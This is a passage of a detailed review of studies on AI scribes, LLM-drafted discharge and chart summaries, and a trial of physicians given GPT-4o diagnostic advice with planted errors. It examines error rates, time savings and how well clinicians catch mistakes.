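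An AI scribe can reverse the meaning of a test result by leaving out one word. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning no loss of the nerves' insulating sheath, but the scribe left out "null".

The LLM can introduce an error even when the transcript is perfect. In one of Fox and colleagues' test consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe's note included "Thumb spica applied". This scribe had been given a transcript instead of audio, so speech recognition cannot have caused the mistake. A second scribe made the same error. Someone who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would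 find the words and might well approve the note, but a clinician who had just fitted a brace would probably notice the error at once.

Finally, the clinician may miss a mistake in the draft or add one while editing. In one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, most scribes also required clinicians to copy and paste the draft into the EHR, where it could end up in the wrong place.

### Two randomised trials and a five-centre study

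Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial of Abridge's scribe at the University of Wisconsin. In that trial, 66 practitioners, 48 of them physicians, began using the scribe at one of three randomly assigned times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The university's hospital system and the US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, and Abridge provided no funding.

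In a much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (*JAMA*, April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. The study was not randomised. It compared the change in scribe users' time with the change in non-users' time over the same months.

| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five centres |
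|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Two months | 24 weeks | June 2023 to August 2025 |
| Time on notes | Nabla: 9.5% less. DAX: no clear change | About 22 minutes less per day | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled visits |
| After-hours work | Not a main outcome | 30 minutes less per day, but the result depends on outliers | No clear change |
| Exhaustion or burnout | Exhaustion down 0.32 (DAX) and 0.23 (Nabla) on a 0–4 scale | Exhaustion and disengagement down 0.44 on a 1–5 scale | Not measured |

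At UCLA, the average time per note in the Nabla group fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. It also fell by 18 seconds among physicians without a scribe, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note. That average includes all visits, but physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of them. If Nabla had no effect on the other notes, it saved more than a minute on each note it drafted.

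DAX users saved no measurable time, but they reported at least as much relief as Nabla users. Their task load score fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 32 points for Nabla users. The Nabla group's improvements in task load and exhaustion were just within the range expected by chance. Stanford clinicians who tried drafted replies had also reported relief without saving time. Physicians in the UCLA trial knew whether they had a scribe, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

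Users of both scribes reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with averages of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common. These reports include only the inaccuracies that physicians noticed. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

The Wisconsin trial found a larger time saving. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that time spent on notes fell by 0.36 hours a day (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.55). This hardly changed when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme observations. But the reduction in after-hours work shrank from 30 minutes a day to about 11 without the top 3% of observations, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, while professional fulfilment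 rose only slightly.

The Wisconsin team also had an LLM rate the quality of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Some notes can contain dangerous errors even when the average is high, and O'Kane and colleagues found that quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety. Because Abridge could update its software without notice, the Wisconsin team monitored the software's performance throughout the trial and found no drift.

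At four of the five centres in the *JAMA* study, eligible clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the results may partly reflect who volunteered. Scribe users saved 16 minutes on documentation but only 13 in the EHR overall, so some of the saved time may have gone to other EHR tasks. They also saw about half a patient more per week. Only 32% of users had the scribe in at least half of their visits, and this group saved 27 minutes on documentation, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*.

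### One note in three

None of these studies counted errors by comparing drafts with recordings. Fox and colleagues did a similar count, using transcripts, in a preprint of August 2026. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, lists a contact address at Composo, a company that evaluates AI. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports the team's disclosure that it builds evaluation tools commercially and used none of its own products for the measurements. Such a company benefits when hospitals worry about error rates, but the team has released its prompts, findings and software so that others can repeat the count.

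The team put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of these, 57 were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were US outpatient visits from a public dataset. The team wrote the other 40, including 30 with planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

LLMs checked the notes for errors. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, then each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes,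 so 31.3% of the notes had at least one (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Different passes often found the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, or roughly one for every two notes. The table shows the five largest groups and the retracted splint.

| Error | Findings | Distinct errors (approximate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
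| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | The note gave the advice for gastroenteritis but left out the diagnosis |
| Invented date | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never took place | 42 | 13 | A rash discussed by telephone appeared as an examination finding |
| Retracted treatment | 11 | 2 | The thumb spica |

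Two doctors checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, who co-wrote the paper, upheld 20 of 21 accepted candidates, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be errors. Either the models rejected many candidates that a doctor would count as errors, or doctors tend to agree when they are shown a possible error.

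The headline figure also depends heavily on the instructions to the models. For a fifth of the notes, the team repeated the check with a more lenient instruction to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%, although the notes, the candidates and the model making the lenient check were the same. In its guidance, NHS England tells organisations to obtain error rates from suppliers, but such a rate means little unless the supplier explains how it decided what to count.

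"One note in three" therefore describes unsigned drafts judged by a strict standard. No clinician reviewed them as part of their work, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors would remain in signed notes. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on where the consultations came from, so the overall figure depends on the mix and isn't a rate for ordinary clinics. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital might supply the name, sex and date of the visit. Without the invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

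The three scribes had error rates of 21%, 40% and 42%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them. The scribe with the lowest rate received transcripts, while the other two worked from audio. It also accounted for all the missing diagnoses in the table.

### Other error counts

Omissions made up only 23% of the findings in the Fox study, a far smaller share than in most other counts. Biro and colleagues (2025) found 127 errors in 44 drafts by two scribes, and 70% of the drafts had at least one. Omissions accounted for 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested five scribes on simulated visits. They omitted or misreported 26.3% of the key clinical facts, and omissions made up 76.3% of all errors.

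The strict instruction probably explains much of this difference. A model can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement, and the models could usually justify leaving it out. They upheld 24.6% of the candidate errors for invented content and 6.1% of those for omissions. The Fox study therefore probably understates omissions, which are the errors clinicians find hardest to notice.

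Studies of live visits rely on clinicians to report errors. SmarterArticles describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians evaluated 356 of their AI-drafted notes. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, close to the 15% in the Fox study, and errors in 5.3% that they rated as a serious or imminent risk to the patient if left uncorrected. The true rates were probably higher, since the physicians could report only what they noticed. The same article reports that Ontario's auditor general examined tests of 20 scribes approved for use in the province. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about patients' mental health.

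Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, but two other studies did. UW Medicine describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 ambient scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters, who did not know who wrote each note, gave the clinicians' notes higher average scores on every aspect of quality. A scribe company's own study, which Fox and colleagues cite, found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

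### What clinicians change in the drafts

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The notes covered 33 specialties and were drafted by two ambient AI scribes. The study included only edited notes, so it can't show how often clinicians leave a draft unchanged. In an Australian outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of drafts without changes.

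Eight researchers classified 713 edited passages, many of which had several kinds of change. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Changes to terminology or tone were much less common. Guo and colleagues grouped the edits into five themes. The right-hand column of the table shows how a draft might have been faithful to the conversation in each case.

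| Theme | Example | Why the draft may have been faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Revising facts and details | A hospitalisation becomes an emergency department visit | The patient may have called it a hospitalisation |
| Adding specialty detail | "Epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" | The clinician may know the type from earlier records |
| Changing the level of certainty | "Due to" becomes "likely due to" | The clinician may have spoken more firmly than they wished to write |
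| Replacing conversational language | "Lexapro" becomes "escitalopram" | Both names refer to the same drug |
| Reorganising and shortening | A long paragraph becomes a numbered plan | The facts may be unchanged |

An edit shows only that the clinician wanted different text. Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits, did not ask the clinicians why they made their edits, and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. Some edits may have added information that nobody mentioned during the visit, and others may have introduced errors. A clinician who deletes "EEG not done", for example, may be removing a false statement or a true but unimportant one.

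Hospitals therefore can't use the amount of editing to measure the share of errors clinicians catch. Neither study provides enough data to calculate that share, because Fox and colleagues identified errors but have no data on clinicians' responses to them, and Guo and colleagues recorded clinicians' edits but didn't count the errors. Fox and colleagues suggest measuring what clinicians catch in the notes from their study as the next step.

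O'Kane and colleagues cite an encouraging study of speech recognition, an older technology, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers caught nearly 90% of the errors, if they added none of their own. The result may not carry over to LLM drafts, because a wrong word from speech recognition often leaves a sentence that no longer makes sense, while an LLM's false sentences tend to read well.

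### Memory and delayed signing

A clinician who has just finished a visit can compare the draft with what they remember. They know whether the visit was by telephone, which diagnosis they gave and whether they fitted a splint, so they could catch several of the errors in the Fox study without opening the transcript. They may also notice omissions, but memory is less reliable for doses and dates, and it won't help if the clinician misheard the patient.

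This advantage fades as the clinician sees other patients. Practitioners in the Wisconsin trial saw a median of 50 patients a week, so a clinician who signs a note two working days late may have seen about 20 other people since the visit. Some will have had similar complaints, and the clinician may remember a conversation about penicillin without being sure which patient it was with. The draft can then fill the gaps in the clinician's memory. After a few days, the clinician may be able to judge only whether the note makes sense, and would then usually miss a well-written hallucination.

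Researchers have measured delays in completing notes, though mainly as a sign of inefficiency. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts study that counted notes left open for at least two business days. The Wisconsin trial tracked how many notes practitioners completed before the next patient and how many they completed on the same day. It is reasonable to infer from how memory works that late reviewers miss more errors, but neither study tested this.

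A scribe could shorten or lengthen the delay before a clinician signs a note. The draft is ready within minutes, so the clinician can sign it before the next patient comes in. But a clinician who has to write a note from memory has good reason to do it soon, and a draft waiting in the EHR makes the task much less urgent. Neither the Wisconsin trial nor the *JAMA* study found a dependable reduction in after-hours work, so many clinicians probably still finish notes in the evening.

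Clinicians with little time can focus on the most likely errors. Fox and colleagues recommend checking five things before signing: allergies and medication, any examination the note describes, the patient's name and sex, the diagnosis given during the visit, and plans the note presents as already carried out. Guo and colleagues also recommend a fixed routine, and would add test details and how certain the note sounds. Healthwatch England found that patients are often the ones who notice errors in scribe notes, so some mistakes get past the clinician's review.

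### Time saved, relief and the work of editing

AI scribes save a modest amount of time. If a clinician sees three patients an hour, the 16 minutes saved in the *JAMA* study come to about 40 seconds per visit. Human scribes may save more. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two emergency departments where they reduced documentation time by 36%, compared with about 10% for the AI scribes in the *JAMA* study, although the settings were very different. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found low-certainty evidence that AI scribes save time. Its pooled estimate is a reduction in documentation time, but the margin of error includes a substantial increase.

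Clinicians often believe they save more time than the EHR log shows. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the log showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants reported saving hours per week outside clinic time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the survey covered all participants and the log analysis covered only frequent users.

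The reported relief is more impressive, though some of the best-known results come from weak studies. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no comparison group. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) describes surveys at two large health systems in which only 22% and 11% of users responded at the end, and clinicians who disliked the software may have stopped answering. The Wisconsin trial is much more convincing because it had a randomised comparison and practitioners completed 99.7% of the surveys.

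Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, says in Mass General Brigham's release that the modest time savings probably don't fully explain the reductions in burnout that earlier studies reported. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, practitioners described paying more attention to the patient and feeling less mental strain. A clinician who doesn't have to type while listening may finish the day less tired even if the notes take just as long.

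Few studies measure how long clinicians spend editing. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That is longer than the 3 minutes 49 seconds that UCLA's Nabla users spent on an average note, with or without the scribe. The simulated drafts may have needed more work, or clinicians may edit more thoroughly when they know researchers are studying their edits.

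The drafts in the test of five scribes averaged 444 words, which would take almost two minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The UCLA physicians therefore had enough time, on average, to read each note once and make some changes, but not to check it against a transcript as well. EHR logs can't show how they divided that time between reading, editing and typing.

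## Discharge documents and other summaries of the record

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary to explain what happened, what changed and what should happen next. An LLM can draft it from the notes, results and orders in the EHR. It can also summarise a chart for a clinician taking over a patient's care. The State of AI, citing the trade outlet Healthcare Dive, reports that Epic's chart summaries were used more than 16 million times a month by February 2026, roughly triple the November figure.

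### A source the reviewer may not have read

A clinician who reviews a visit note can compare it with a conversation they took part in, but a discharge summary draws on days or weeks of notes by many people, and the doctor who signs it may have read only some of them. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, one patient in five arrives with a chart of around 200,000 words, which would take almost 14 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

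Researchers at NYU Langone Health simulated these conditions in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They gave resident doctors ten minutes to look through each patient's record, enough time to read about 2,400 words, and three minutes to edit a summary of the hospital stay.

The LLMs in that study could not process a whole record at once either. GPT-3.5 first summarised each note of more than 500 characters. GPT-4 combined these into daily summaries, listed what had changed from one day to the next, and wrote the draft mainly from the admission note and those lists. These summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can process much more text at a time, which makes the workaround unnecessary. Epic has added citations that link facts in the draft to the original notes.

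Citations make it quicker to check what a draft contains, but they don't help a reviewer find facts that it leaves out. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) describe software for patients admitted with heart failure that uses a disease-specific "summary bundle" to extract information from the notes and then writes the summary. This may help with omissions, because a reviewer who knows what the bundle covers can look for gaps.

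Omissions are common in these documents too. Epocrates describes a live pilot of 384 discharges, in which physicians used the AI's text in 57% of their final notes. They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts and reported missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and invented content in 2%. TechTarget reports that the physicians rated 88% of the drafts as having no potential for harm. One draft seemed likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators judged that it posed no risk. As with visit notes, these figures include only the errors that the physicians noticed.

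AI drafts can omit central information. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch academic hospital, examined the 20 AI summaries (6.8%) that scored two or less out of five for completeness. Ten lacked the clinical course, the account of what happened during the stay, and nine lacked the management plan.

The likely errors also vary between sections of a document. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and omissions in 47%. Hallucinations were most common in the plan, while omissions were concentrated in the history and the physical examination. GPT-4 is an old model and the rates are out of date, but this pattern may still be useful to reviewers.

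### The paediatric discharge trial

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial that measured which errors clinicians remove from discharge documents. The researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to either conventional or AI-drafted documents. Staff assembled the conventional documents from templates. An open-weight LLM (one that anyone can download) drafted the others on the hospital's own computers, and a clinician reviewed each draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI-drafted ones.

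The AI drafts made no measurable difference to how well families understood the record at follow-up (difference in comprehension −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers considered seriously consequential, but 58 AI-drafted records are too few to rule out a serious discrepancy in as many as one in 20. Almost a quarter of the children were also missing from the analysis.

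The drafts contained equal numbers of two kinds of error, and clinicians were much better at catching one of them.

| Error in the draft | Number | Removed or corrected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Both kinds together | 44 | 24 | 55% |

These numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 95% for the additions and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations.

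Yesil's explanation is that doctors easily spot claims with no support in the chart but skim past plausible expansions of medical shorthand. Doctors write "MS" for both multiple sclerosis and mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either could seem plausible in a summary. A clinician who already knows what the abbreviation meant may not read the full phrase closely. The next doctor, or a parent, sees only the wrong phrase and may have no reason to doubt it.

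Of the 20 errors left after review, 16 were wrongly expanded abbreviations and 4 were unsupported additions. A hospital could reduce the abbreviation errors without asking clinicians to read more carefully. For example, the software could expand only the abbreviations on a list that each department has approved.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but 20 of the 44 errors survived, so a high edit rate does not mean that the review was thorough. As with replies and visit notes, the number of edits includes changes of style and leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

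To calculate a catch rate, a hospital needs someone other than the reviewer to find the errors in the unedited draft and then look for each one in the signed document. Yesil recommends this kind of audit. The hospital must keep its drafts to do it, and many hospitals don't keep them for long.

### Y-KNOT-EDN in Seoul

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, compared unedited drafts, reviewed drafts and manually written notes. Their software, Y-KNOT-EDN, drafts discharge notes for the emergency department of a 2,400-bed hospital in Seoul. It uses a version of Meta's Llama 3 small enough to run on site and further trained on medical text and 592 of the department's cases. The software uses only the initial emergency record and either the consultation request, if the patient saw a specialist, or the list of prescriptions,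 if not. The team chose these parts of the record because they were reliable.

Six emergency physicians first wrote notes by hand for 50 past cases in a simulated EHR. After an hour's break, they edited the LLM's drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other emergency physicians then rated every version from 1 to 5 without knowing how it had been produced.

| | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Reviewed draft |
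|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Median time | 69.5 seconds | – | 32.0 seconds |

The drafts cut the median time by more than half, and the saving was largest for patients who had seen several specialists. But the physicians always wrote by hand first, so they already knew each case when they edited the draft, which Song and colleagues acknowledge may have helped. A doctor who first learned about a case from the draft would need longer to check it properly.

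The physicians mostly kept the LLM's wording. On a scale of textual overlap from 0 to 1, their reviewed notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the notes they had written themselves at least an hour earlier. For one of the six physicians, the reviewed notes were about equally close to both.

Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for errors and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This catch rate of 83% is almost the same as the rate for unsupported additions in the paediatric trial, but it comes from a single error.

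Six drafts had omissions, and 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those cases left out the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing facts were not critical to safety. They may be right, though busy doctors can also overlook important facts. The study reports how often the physicians caught the invention, but not how often they restored the missing items when they edited the drafts.

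### When review makes a text worse

In the Seoul study, review made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The differences were small and may not be real. The raters saw the same 50 drafts six times, alongside notes by each of the six physicians, and may have come to recognise them. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the reviewed notes were still more concise than the drafts, but no other difference was clear. That analysis used a sixth of the ratings, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness.

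Review had a much better effect in the Kyoto trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. On a scale from 0 to 10, discharge summaries averaged 6.0 as unedited AI drafts, 6.9 when physicians wrote them from scratch and 7.8 when physicians edited the drafts. For referrals, the averages were 5.3, 6.8 and 8.0, in the same order. Only one ophthalmologist rated each case, so these scores are also uncertain.

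One explanation that fits both sets of results is that physicians edit drafts towards what they would have written themselves. In Kyoto, the drafts were worse than what physicians wrote unaided, so the physicians could see what to improve. In Seoul, the drafts were wordier than the physicians' own notes, and editing made them more concise. But the drafts were also more complete and more correct than those notes, and editing made them less so. A physician who shortens a paragraph may well delete a fact that they would never have included.

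As models improve, their unedited drafts will probably be better than doctors' own documents more often. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of 645 drafts by GPT-4o mini, a small model, with 649 summaries by clinicians at five London hospitals. Physicians who checked both sets against the full records were 22.2 percentage points more likely to consider the AI's drafts ready to sign with few or no edits. They gave 26.2% of the drafts a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries.

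The London patients stayed for a median of only three days, so the result may not apply to long and complicated admissions. An earlier comparison of 100 hospital stays, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, found that overall quality was comparable but the LLM's summaries contained more errors. They also had a higher average score for potential harm, although both scores were low (0.84 for the LLM and 0.36 for the physicians, on a scale from 0 to 7).

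A draft that is better than a doctor's note on average can still contain a dangerous mistake. In Seoul, average correctness fell slightly after review, but five of the six physicians removed from the draft a treatment that never took place. If a hospital's drafts are already good, it could ask reviewers to correct factual errors and add what is missing, but otherwise leave the text alone. That would keep the main benefit of review and avoid some of the damage done by reviewers' edits.

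A reviewed AI draft can also end up with more errors than a reviewed human one, even if the review doesn't make the draft worse. In the NYU Langone study, residents edited summaries written by an LLM and by the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. They changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the doctors'. Attending physicians then compared the edited versions for invented or erroneous content. They judged that the doctor's version had less in 52 of 200 comparisons and the LLM's had less in 19, and they saw no difference in the other 129.

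The edited LLM summaries were more complete, so they were not worse overall. But the residents edited less of the text that ended up with more errors, which is another reason not to treat a low edit rate as a sign of accuracy. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, links the result to readers' tendency to trust polished AI text.

### The Mount Sinai preprint

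A preprint by Bodanki and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai examines IP Insights, an Epic tool that summarises inpatient records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 encounters across seven hospitals.

The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into "atomic content units", or individual pieces of information, and flagged those it classified as hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where its labels matched those of physicians for 96.95% of 295 units. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units.

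The headline figure is therefore the share of individual claims that were hallucinated, not the share of summaries containing a hallucination. The summaries averaged about 60 claims each, of which about seven were flagged. Most summaries probably contained at least one hallucination, although the errors could be concentrated in some. The rate also gives a wrong date the same weight as an invented diagnosis.

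The detector disagreed with the physicians on about 3% of units in a test of five summaries. If that held for all the summaries, the true share of false units could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether the detector tended to flag correct units or miss false ones. Five summaries are too few to assume this with much confidence.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this "cherry-picking", which is too harsh without knowing what the other notes contained. Hospital doctors copy a lot of text forward from one day's notes to the next, so a good summary might safely ignore many of them. Still, 5.8% is very low, and a clinician who assumes the summary covers the whole record could easily miss something important.

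The summaries also changed when the tool ran again. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, 32.7% had identical wording and 37.9% had the same meaning. Two accurate summaries can emphasise different facts, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean one was wrong. But two doctors caring for the same patient could read different accounts of the case, and checking one version would not verify the other.

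In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Summaries had an average of seven flagged claims each, so it is worrying that so many clinicians were comfortable, though Yesil Science presents the second figure as evidence of scepticism. Clinicians may also read a chart summary only to get up to date, and because they don't have to sign it, nothing in the process forces them to check it.

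### The accountability paradox

Checking everything takes time, even when there is little to correct. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their pilot of reports on whether patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. The three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text on average across 24 reports. They raised and corrected one minor concern and found no safety-critical problems. They rated the drafts' quality 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant equal to the reports they normally wrote by hand.

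Despite this, the physicians did not think the drafts saved them time. They rated time and effort saved at 4.79 on average, where 5 again meant no different from their usual practice, and the difference could easily be due to chance. One physician rated the software the same as writing by hand, one rated it worse and one slightly better.

Zhang and colleagues call this the "accountability paradox". A physician is responsible for everything in a report, including the parts an LLM wrote, and can't know in advance which sentence is wrong. So the physician has to check all of it, however accurate the drafts usually are. Better drafts reduce editing time but not the time spent reading and checking. These reports take at least 15 minutes to write by hand, and checking the patient's data may already have been most of that work.

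The pilot is weak evidence for such a general claim. Zhang and colleagues asked the physicians to rate the time saved instead of timing them. Three physicians are too few to represent the profession, and they may have been unusually careful because they were testing new software. Physicians in other studies did finish sooner with drafts. In Seoul, they took a median of 32 seconds per note, and at Sankara Eye Hospital doctors approved unchanged answers in about 21 seconds.

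Those faster reviews don't refute the paradox, because it concerns what physicians have to do if they take full responsibility for the text. A physician can avoid it by checking less, but then accepts responsibility for errors they had little chance of finding. The paediatric trial suggests what can happen in practice, as clinicians there edited most of the drafts but still signed documents with 16 wrong abbreviations.

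Zhang and colleagues propose selective verification, in which the software would show a confidence level for each part of a draft. Physicians would check the low-confidence parts more closely and approve the document section by section. Zhang and colleagues also want liability and insurance rules to recognise this way of working.

Selective verification would save time safely only if the software could identify its own likely errors. An LLM may expand an abbreviation wrongly with high confidence, and a physician would then skip the phrase that needed checking. Instead of relying on confidence alone, hospitals could use audits to find which errors their clinicians tend to miss, then highlight the parts of every draft where those errors could occur.

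## Diagnostic advice with planted errors

Clinicians also ask LLMs what might be wrong with a patient and what to do next. These answers are much harder to check than draft notes.

### Why advice is harder to check than a summary

A reviewer can check a discharge summary against the notes behind it. If it lists a drug the patient never took, the medication chart will show the mistake. But the reviewer can't look up in the record whether a patient's breathlessness comes from a clot in the lung or a failing heart. They have to redo part of the reasoning by weighing the findings again, thinking of diagnoses the model left out, and judging whether the proposed tests would distinguish between the possible causes. The right answer may emerge only days later, if at all.

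Some of the advice rests on facts that a clinician can look up. In one of the trials described below, the model described a patient as having a fever when the temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C). A participant noticed the error, and the model corrected it. Deciding whether the diagnosis still held without the fever required judgement.

Clinicians save no time if they redo all of the reasoning, so they are strongly tempted to do less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Automation bias should therefore be a greater danger with diagnostic advice than with notes.

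### Flawed advice in half the cases

Researchers in Lahore ran a randomised trial, published in NEJM AI in 2026, with 44 physicians practising in Pakistan. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written vignettes, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. The other half's recommendations contained no deliberate errors.

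The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each vignette, the physician listed three diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point, and the findings for and against it earned up to two points each. The final choice earned one point if reasonable and two if it was the best answer. Partly correct next steps earned one point and fully correct ones earned two. The total was converted to a percentage. The markers did not know which advice a physician had received.

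According to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), though the journal version gives a different interval. For the final diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference in the preprint was 18.3 points.

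About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Consulting it was optional, so the physicians who followed a planted error had chosen to look at the recommendation. The similar rates also suggest that encountering errors did not deter many participants from using the advice.

The 14-point difference is an average over all six vignettes, only three of which had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points, which is a better guide to how much one bad recommendation can lower a score. The average loss in practice would depend on how often the model is wrong. If 5% of cases had errors instead of half, the same 28-point loss would lower the average score by only 1.4 points, and the benefit of good advice in the other 95% could easily outweigh it.

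This calculation assumes that physicians would not become more complacent with a better model. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and their remaining errors may also differ from the ones the researchers planted. Researchers can plant an error in an easy case, where an attentive doctor should spot it, but a model's own errors are more likely to occur in difficult cases, where the doctor may be struggling too.

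The trial also had no group without advice, so some of the difference may reflect help the control group got from correct recommendations rather than harm from wrong ones. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether 20 hours of training reduced automation bias, only that it didn't remove it. Only 44 physicians took part, and they worked from vignettes without examining patients or choosing which questions to ask, so the trial gives limited evidence of how doctors behave in a clinic.

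### Experience and explanations

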